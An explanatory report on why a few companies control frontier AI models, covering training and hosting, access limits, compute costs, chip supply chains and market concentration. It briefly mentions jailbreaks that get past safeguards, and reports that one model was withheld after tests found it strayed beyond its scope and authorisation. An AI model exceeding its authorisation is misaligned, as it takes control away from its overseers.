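# Why a few companies control the most capable AI, and why people object to the limits on its use

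## What is a frontier model, and how can its maker limit who uses it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, repairing a program and reading a chart, whereas older AI systems each did one job. A model leaves the frontier as more capable ones appear. GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019 but is far from the frontier today. The company OpenAI announced it in February of that year and at first withheld it for fear of misuse. It could write a reasonable passage on a familiar subject about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

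Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest models that the public can now use. Each keeps its models on computers it owns or rents and sells only the answers, so it can decide who gets answers, to which questions, and at what price. Since June 2026 the US government has also taken part in those decisions. The companies have this power because of how AI models are made and run.

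### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The weights start out arbitrary, so the network produces meaningless output. To train it, developers repeatedly feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the right one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. OpenAI trained GPT-2, which had about 1.5 billion weights, only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet.

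The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, divides the work on current models into stages. In pre-training, the model learns a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training needs less computing but much more human labour. Developers train the model further on examples from one field, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. The computation that produces a model is called a training run. The processing power it uses is called compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips and hours. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which the developer spends before anyone can use the system.

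Training produces what is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a process called inference, a computer turns a request into numbers, combines them with the weights, and produces an answer piece by piece, without changing the weights. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but answering millions of users takes a lot. Newer "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, also need more compute for each request. So a company needs a lot of hardware to serve a frontier model as well as to train one.

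Copying the file, by contrast, costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the maker's permission. Control over access therefore depends mostly on who has the file.

### Hosted access and published weights

Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the maker controls. Customers reach the model through an app, a website, or an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Every request and answer passes through the maker's systems, so the maker can check a request before the model processes it, charge for it, record it, or stop serving the model altogether.

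Anthropic did all four of these things to one model, Claude Fable 5, within four days. In its launch announcement of 9 June 2026, the company described filters on several subjects and priced the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often less than a word.) It also required all traffic to be kept for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread across many requests. On 12 June, after the US government intervened, Anthropic suspended access, which would not have stopped a copy on a customer's own disk from working.

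An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes the weights for anyone to download. The maker may have trained it to refuse certain requests, but users can train it to stop refusing, and they can leave out any filter that runs as a separate program. The maker also can't recall the model once people have copies. Many researchers want open weights because much the same freedom lets them examine the model, adapt it to their own data, and count on it still being available next year.

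Hosting a model still gives its maker only imperfect control over its use. Users find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Competitors can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one, although distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing model. An update in the same series, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models. If that estimate still holds, a company that withholds an ability from the public is mostly delaying access to it, because a downloadable model may well have the same ability a year later.

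### Five kinds of limit

Makers of hosted models limit their use in five ways.

1. Filters on requests. A safety classifier, a separate automatic system, reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges risky. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.
2. Vetting of users. The company gives people or organisations it has checked a version with some filters removed. OpenAI reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.
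3. Price and usage caps. OpenAI charges developers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, as Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported. That is four times the rate for its everyday model, Sol.
4. Exclusion by country. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority ownership from China, or from other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate.
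5. Non-release. OpenAI called off the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*.

The reasons for these limits differ, and a customer may not know which one applies. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in its monthly subscriptions for only two weeks. It planned to charge by use from 23 June and to return the model to subscriptions once it had enough computing capacity. A student whose subscription no longer covers the model has hit a limit unrelated to danger, unlike a virologist whose question goes to Opus 4.8.

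A company can also use a model internally for months without selling it, so the most capable model at any moment may be one that no outsider can use. Before releasing Fable 5.2, the current version of Fable, in November, Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. That took 11 days, compared with 30 hours for a team of 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026).

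### The staged release of GPT-2

Companies have withheld language models on safety grounds since at least GPT-2. OpenAI described the model's abilities in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, but did not release its weights, training data or training code. The company worried that people would generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and listed fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing among the likely uses. It released a much smaller version for outsiders to experiment with. OpenAI called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer organisations would be able to publish one at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences.

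Some researchers objected at once. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called the announcement the end of the company's "love affair with open source".

In May 2019 OpenAI called its approach "staged release", meaning that it would release a family of models gradually, pausing to study the effects of each. MIT Technology Review put the February version at 8% of the full model's size. The May version was roughly a quarter of the full size, and one about half the size followed in August. In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected partners in AI and security research. It published the full model, including the weights, on 5 November.

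The findings published with this last release give some idea of what the nine-month staged release achieved. When Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version, which was already public, scored 6.72, so the last release added little. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda by doing so itself for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had so far seen "no strong evidence" of misuse in the world.

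That last result may mean that the danger was never large, or that the delay helped. The experiment had no clean comparison, because OpenAI could not rule out misuse it had failed to notice, and other developers had released larger language models before the full GPT-2 came out. It did establish a procedure of giving access to a few trusted users first and everyone else later. Anthropic followed the same order in 2026 with its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5. In June 2026 the public got hosted access with filters, rather than the model weights that OpenAI had released in 2019.

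### From GPT-2 to the November pause

The main dates so far are these:

- February to November 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four steps, from the smallest version to the full model.
- April 2026: Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, and to nobody else.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use.
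- 12 June to 1 July 2026: Fable 5 is offline. The US government had it pulled three days after launch, as Pritchard (2026), in *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch*, recounted.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, a first for the company. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
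- 30 November 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discloses that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported.

More than six years separate the first entry from the second, and everything after that falls within eight months.

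As of early December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested these models on 206 hard professional tasks from fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance. Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon came fifth with 10.9%, the highest score for a model from any other company.

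Those scores partly reflect the filters, because safety classifiers sometimes intervened in the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks and lowered the totals for Astra and Fable. Kan and colleagues therefore made a second ranking without those fields, and considered both rankings defensible. The first is closer to what a customer can get from a model, while the second is closer to what the model can do.

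### Who can build, and who may use

Public debate about frontier AI often merges the question of who can build a frontier model with the question of who may use one that already exists. Building one takes compute, money and skilled staff. Access to an existing model depends on decisions by its maker and, lately, by the US government.

Limits on who can build frontier models can exist without limits on who can use them, and vice versa. If only one company could afford to train frontier models but it published the weights of each one, it would have a monopoly on building them, but anyone with the hardware could use them. If twenty companies trained them and a law required all twenty to use the same filters, the market would be competitive, but the virologist would still get the weaker model's answer. Loosening the filters would not help a start-up that cannot pay for a training run.

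The two questions affect each other. If twenty suppliers each set their own rules, a refusal from one is only a nuisance because the customer can go to another. When only two or three companies sell the most capable models and all of them refuse a customer, that customer has to use a weaker model or none.

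## Why can so few companies train one?

Compute is the largest expense in developing a frontier model, and its cost grows severalfold each year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, has broken down what MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic spent in 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain.

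| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for answering customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (under staff) | 27% | 15% |

Compute of both kinds took 57% of MiniMax's spending, 62% of Z.ai's and 70% of Anthropic's.

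Anthropic's costs have since risen above the figures in that table. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's share-sale filing that its operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The quarter's compute and infrastructure spending was somewhat over half of total operating expenses, which also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

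### Chips, buildings, people and data

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, launched its H100 in 2022 at $34,000 each. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At the launch price, 100,000 H100s would cost $3.4 billion, excluding networking, a building and power.

The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use. A typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers account for 60% of the cost of owning it, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI puts the total at about $8.5 billion a year when it spreads the construction cost over the life of the equipment. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that, or 7%, at the prices and usage Epoch AI assumes, so a developer that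 can pay for the chips can pay for the power too. It is harder to find a site with a gigawatt to spare and then wait about two years for the building.

Staff pay, including shares, made up 15% of spending at MiniMax, 23% at Z.ai and at most 30% at Anthropic. These figures probably understate how much people matter, because compute alone doesn't explain which companies lead. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet its models now compete with OpenAI's for first place. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceX, which is not one of the three companies with the strongest public models. Some of the difference must come from people, methods and data, which are harder to measure than chips.

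Of the inputs, data has the least well documented costs. Besides text, developers now need training environments, which are practice settings where a model attempts a task and software scores the result. For example, an environment might contain a program with a bug and tests that pass once the model fixes it. None of the three developers' figures lists data or environments separately. The two Chinese companies' figures presumably include some of this cost under "other", which also covers expenses ranging from offices to advertising, and some under staff. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) lists data alongside compute and models as a bottleneck, because exclusive licences and proprietary formats can shut out competitors. That may well be right, but nobody has estimated the cost of data in a way that allows a comparison with chips.

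Companies also have to pay for experiments. Before committing to a long final run, researchers train many smaller models to test ideas about design and data, and plenty of those ideas fail. Company accounts don't separate this work from the final run, but the totals give some idea of its size. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates from Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive single run by any company in the hundreds of millions. Even several runs of that size would leave a large part of the $4.1 billion for experiments, post-training and smaller models. A newcomer that could afford only one final run would have to get the design right the first time.

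### The cost of one training run

Engineers estimate the compute for a run with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations each weight requires per token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more.

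Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, N counts only the weights in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the model's training compute as 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the rule implies about 15 trillion tokens of training data.

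A training run of 10²⁷ operations would be about twice the size of the largest on record, Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5 × 10²⁶. Training a model with 1.7 trillion active weights on 100 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁷ operations. Each H100 chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, around 40% of its peak speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

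- Dividing 10²⁷ by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 694 million chip-hours.
- At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $1.4 billion.
- A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 6,940 hours, or 289 days.

Most developers would find 289 days too long, because competitors would release several models in the meantime. They can shorten the run by adding chips, which leaves the number of chip-hours unchanged, or by using faster ones. Suppose a newer chip is 2.5 times as fast and rents for $2.50 an hour. It does twice as much work per dollar, so the same run costs about $0.7 billion, and 100,000 of these chips finish in 116 days. Such a doubling is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation a dollar buys was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average gain since 2023 is 49% a year.

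Developers have spent these savings, and much more, on larger runs. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), they expected the largest models to cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's November 2026 update puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while computation per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that costs grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

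Poleg's chart shows slower growth. The most expensive run with an estimate costs only about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, or roughly a doubling each year. Developers now publish very little about their largest runs, so the newest ones may be missing from the database. Spending may also have shifted from the one big run towards experiments and post-training. Either way, the cost of leading is at least doubling each year.

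All of these estimates include only the cost of the chips for the time a run uses them, but the cluster's owner has to pay for the whole cluster. In the example, a run that costs $1.4 billion needs $3.4 billion of H100s at their launch price and uses them for 289 days. Epoch AI found that developers typically keep training frontier models with a leading chip for about four years after its release. The owner therefore needs three more years of profitable work for the chips, and misjudging how long they will remain useful is expensive. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt centre, the yearly cost is about $7 billion if the equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three.

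A developer can avoid this risk by renting. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel put the rent for a gigawatt at $10 billion to $13 billion a year, somewhat above Epoch AI's central estimate for owning one. Renting lets a company enter without $38 billion to put down, but the company would still owe at least $10 billion a year for a cluster of that size before it has a product.

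### How revenue pays for the next model

Customers make a large cluster affordable, since the chips can serve paid requests when they aren't training. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cumulative advantage in which access to compute allows a company to build better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure.

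Anthropic is the clearest case because its accounts are now public. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it took in $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It spent slightly more than that, and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

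Investors speed the process up by paying for compute before the revenue arrives. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion. Mowshowitz also points to a second loop in the filing. Anthropic's core plan is to have its models speed up the research that produces their successors, which, if it works, would turn a lead in models into a lead in research as well. The company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this.

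Companies with less revenue go through the loop much more slowly. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025 and took in $27 million.

Large compute commitments can also hurt the company that makes them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's commitments are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. Price reductions and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Growing faster than planned is expensive too. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter, and that it blamed mainly those contracts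 for turning a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. Anthropic says short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. A start-up that can't sign for years ahead would presumably pay the higher price for all its compute.

### The companies that supply the chips

Compute is expensive at short notice because supply can't keep up with demand, and supply depends on a handful of firms. Nvidia designed about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025, and its chips provided over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. Nearly all the designers except Huawei use one manufacturer, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC needs machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of equipment for printing the finest circuits. TSMC also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast type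 of memory that now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components.

Competition authorities have a standard measure for markets like these. The market concentration index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage market shares, and it runs from near 0 for many small firms to 10,000 for a single one. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each step in the supply of AI:

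| Step | Suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | One firm with close to 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | Three firms with about two-thirds | 1,410 |

Akimitsu argues that public debate concentrates on the wrong end of the supply chain, since the companies that sell models and cloud services are the least concentrated part of it. This is correct as a description of market shares, but newcomers hoping to train frontier models have fewer cloud providers to choose from than it suggests. The index for cloud computing counts everyone who rents out servers, and few of them could supply 100,000 connected AI chips to one customer.

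ASML's monopoly on lithography limits the total supply of chips, but it does not in itself favour one AI developer over another, since its machines end up serving all of them. Every supplier has to expand in step, and when one falls behind, the customers who reserved capacity early get the chips. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cited an estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold. Google has some protection from these shortages because it designs its own chips, and its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter.

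Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers, including the cloud companies for their own products. The world has enough hardware for more frontier training runs than now take place, but a new developer would need enough money from revenue or investors to outbid the current users.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

Governments can also decide who gets chips. Akimitsu notes that a higher price for an input early in the supply chain hardly changes the cost of the final product, so the main danger at a chokepoint is losing the supply altogether. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

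Chinese developers found ways around the restriction. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Other developers avoided importing chips by renting Nvidia hardware in data centres outside China.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets rented computing. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to keep companies from using remote computing to get round the existing limits on physical shipments of chips. According to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides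 "significant" compute to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears they will be diverted from there, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

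Domestic hardware can't yet make up for the chips that Chinese developers could lose this way. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### Do efficiency gains open the field?

Many people in the industry have doubted that the leaders' advantage can last. According to a Google memo leaked in 2023, neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting barrier against competitors (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The argument is that if researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, a small company will soon be able to train what only a giant can train today.

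The first half of this is true. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that the best open models that run on an ordinary consumer graphics card reach frontier performance within about a year. Du reports that OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and that by 2025 Google charged $0.10 for a far better model.

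But the cheap models are always behind the most capable ones. Du splits the market by price and finds that the cheapest models halve in price about every 1.1 years, while prices for flagship models show almost no trend. The statistical fit is loose even for the cheapest models, so the exact rate is unreliable, but the difference between the two groups is large. The worked example shows why training costs behave similarly. A company that repeats the 10²⁷-operation run a year later pays about $0.9 billion instead of $1.4 billion because of better chips alone, and even less if better software lets it use fewer operations. A company that keeps up with the fivefold growth in compute benefits from the same efficiency gains but puts the savings into a bigger run, which costs about $4.7 billion.

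DeepSeek-V3 is the usual counterexample. Its final training run cost $5.4 million, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $340 million, 63 times as much. Du attributes the gap to better design, because Chinese and American developers pay about the same for each operation and DeepSeek used 115 times fewer operations. This rules out cheaper computing as the explanation, but a good part of the difference may be that OpenAI was attempting a larger model. Even if DeepSeek had used all 671 billion weights for every token, its compute would have been 18 times as high, still only about a sixth of GPT-4.5's.

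The $5.4 million also covers only a single run, and the accounts of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors suggest that one run can be a small part of the total cost. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute for research and training in six months, about 34 times as much, and MiniMax spent $142 million in nine months. These sums are small beside Anthropic's $4.1 billion, and they show that a company can follow the frontier, at some distance, on a few per cent of a leader's budget. They are still far more than a university laboratory or an ordinary start-up can afford.

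The Chinese developers are also building bigger models. Kimi K3, which the company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. It came closer to the American models than earlier open-weight models had, but was still behind the American models on cyber tasks. If clever design had made large clusters unnecessary, China would have much less demand for smuggled chips or chips rented abroad.

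## Is the frontier held by one firm, three, or many?

Published measures of concentration in AI range from the equivalent of two equal competitors to twenty. They differ because some count sales or usage, and others count models released, the countries they come from, or the companies with anything to sell. None of them counts the companies that have the best model for a given hard task, of which there are usually between one and three.

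### How the concentration index works

A small invented market shows how the market concentration index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares, behaves. Suppose four companies sell translation software, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring the shares gives large companies most of the weight. The leader has 40% of sales but accounts for more than half of the index. If the smallest company split into ten companies with 1% each, the market would have thirteen sellers instead of four, but the index would fall only to 2,910. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so if the companies with 20% and 10% merged, it would rise by 400.

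Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index value. For the invented market, that number is 3.3. Expressing concentration this way makes very different markets easier to compare.

### What the published figures count

The table below compares the main measures. Du calculated the index for paid model services, the number of developers comes from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, and the other figures come from Akimitsu.

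| What is counted | Figure | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Paid model services, early 2023 | HHI 4,558 | 2.2 firms |
| Paid model services, early 2026 | HHI 2,086 | 4.8 firms |
| Usage on the OpenRouter marketplace, July 2026 | HHI 1,149 | 8.7 firms |
| Frontier model releases by developer, 2025 | HHI about 490 | 20 firms |
| Frontier model releases by country, January to July 2026 | HHI about 5,539 | 1.8 countries |
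| Cloud computing, 2025 | HHI 1,410; the top three firms have 63% | 7.1 firms |
| Developers of language models | 9 in January 2024, 47 in April 2026 | not an index |

The index for paid services fell by 54.2% in three years, mostly because OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. That drop alone would have lowered the index by 3,069 points, but OpenAI's rivals added back about 600 as their combined share grew from 35% to 66%. One of them, DeepSeek, went from nothing to 13% within 18 months.

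These shares are poorly supported. The datasets Du describes cover prices and model characteristics, and Du gives no source for the shares when discussing concentration. They are very unlikely to be shares of revenue, because China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The market for paid model services is highly concentrated under current US merger guidelines, which set the threshold at an index of 1,800. Du describes the market's index of 2,086 as "moderately concentrated", which was correct under the guidelines that US competition agencies adopted in 2010, when the threshold was 2,500. In 2023 the agencies returned to 1,800, the threshold they had used from 1982 until 2010. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice confirmed on 18 February 2025 that the 2023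 guidelines remained in effect. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide updated in July, says that they still shape merger review.

A company breaks no rule by selling in a concentrated market, but the label matters when companies want to merge. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The companies can rebut this presumption. Based on Du's market-share figures, the index would rise by 884 points if OpenAI bought DeepSeek.

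### Why the measures disagree

OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026 its largest provider had 19% of the usage and every other provider had less than 16%, which is why the index is so low. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as disproportionately young companies and start-ups that build apps. The data also leave out anyone who doesn't go through OpenRouter, such as a person who uses ChatGPT directly or a bank that buys straight from Anthropic.

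Measuring by usage also gives cheap models as much weight as expensive ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability. By July 2026 Chinese developers had about 66% of usage on OpenRouter, but they earn only a small fraction of the industry's revenue. An index based on revenue would probably be well above 1,149.

The figure of 490 counts every release equally, regardless of how many people use the model. It also depends on a generous definition of the frontier. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models in 2025, and they can't all have been at or near the highest capability at the time. The low index shows that many organisations can train a respectable large model, but it gives little indication of how many can train the best one.

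Akimitsu finds the highest concentration in the table when grouping the same kind of data by country. The 2026 value is based on only 23 models and matches a split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries. If three of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would be about 4,700. The last full year, 2025, is a better guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, which puts the index at a little over 4,000. Computing power is at least as concentrated, since Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of what the industry uses to develop and run frontier systems.

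The OECD's count rises with every new entrant, however small. In April 2026 it included 47 developers with 453 language models on the market, up from 22 models in January 2024. Demirer and colleagues count every creator that has ever appeared on OpenRouter, and their total rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. The number of creators with closed models stayed at ten from April 2025 onwards, so nearly all the newcomers publish their weights.

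The OECD also has a stricter count, which includes only developers with a model that is the best available at its price. Eight developers now qualify, up from two three years earlier. This is a reasonable measure of choice for someone with a budget. But a developer can qualify with a mediocre model if nothing better is as cheap, so even these eight don't all compete for the most demanding work.

### Who has the best model for a hard task

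For most purposes, the larger counts are the relevant ones. Demirer and colleagues ranked usage by model ability and found that even at the 90th percentile, customers were using models well below the best available. Customers used much weaker models for most translation and role-play. The main exception was programming, where they stayed close to the frontier.

A programmer looking for an obscure security flaw, or a chemist with a question that most models get wrong, has far fewer options. If only two models can do the job, the other 45 developers are irrelevant to these users. Akimitsu argues that a concentration figure is informative when the market is defined by what customers can't easily replace, and uses this to justify separate figures for lithography and memory chips. By the same reasoning, the hardest tasks are a separate market, and a single index for all model usage doesn't show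 how concentrated that market is.

The available rankings suggest how small that market is. OpenAI and Anthropic made all of the top four models in Kan and colleagues' test of professional tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that, on 1 September, the top four models on a widely used index of general ability were closed and the next four were open-weight.

For dangerous abilities, the frontier can narrow to one or two firms. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group, so most customers could use no more than one of the two models.

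### How long a lead lasts

GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each led the ability ranking for roughly a year, according to Demirer and colleagues. Other companies began to take the lead in about April 2024, and the most-used model on OpenRouter now typically keeps first place for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had accounted for just 20% of usage that August, and none of them had existed that February. The OECD likewise found that a model stays on its price and quality frontier for only a few months.

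This is good evidence that the leaders compete hard with one another, and falling prices also suggest this. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

This turnover is weaker evidence that newcomers can displace the leaders. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter usage at some point in 2025, but all three were already well-funded developers of closed models. Some turnover is also a company replacing its own model. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took their customers mainly from older versions of Sonnet. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a high score for general ability in June, its Fable 5.1 passed that score in September, and its Fable 5.2 was in first place in early December.

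Customers don't always follow the ranking either. More than half of the companies that Demirer and colleagues observed used a single model in a given month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their usage.

### The test of Kimi K3

An open-weight model that matched the best closed ones would change the count more than another hosted competitor, because its maker could not refuse anyone access. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how close the Chinese company Moonshot had come with Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

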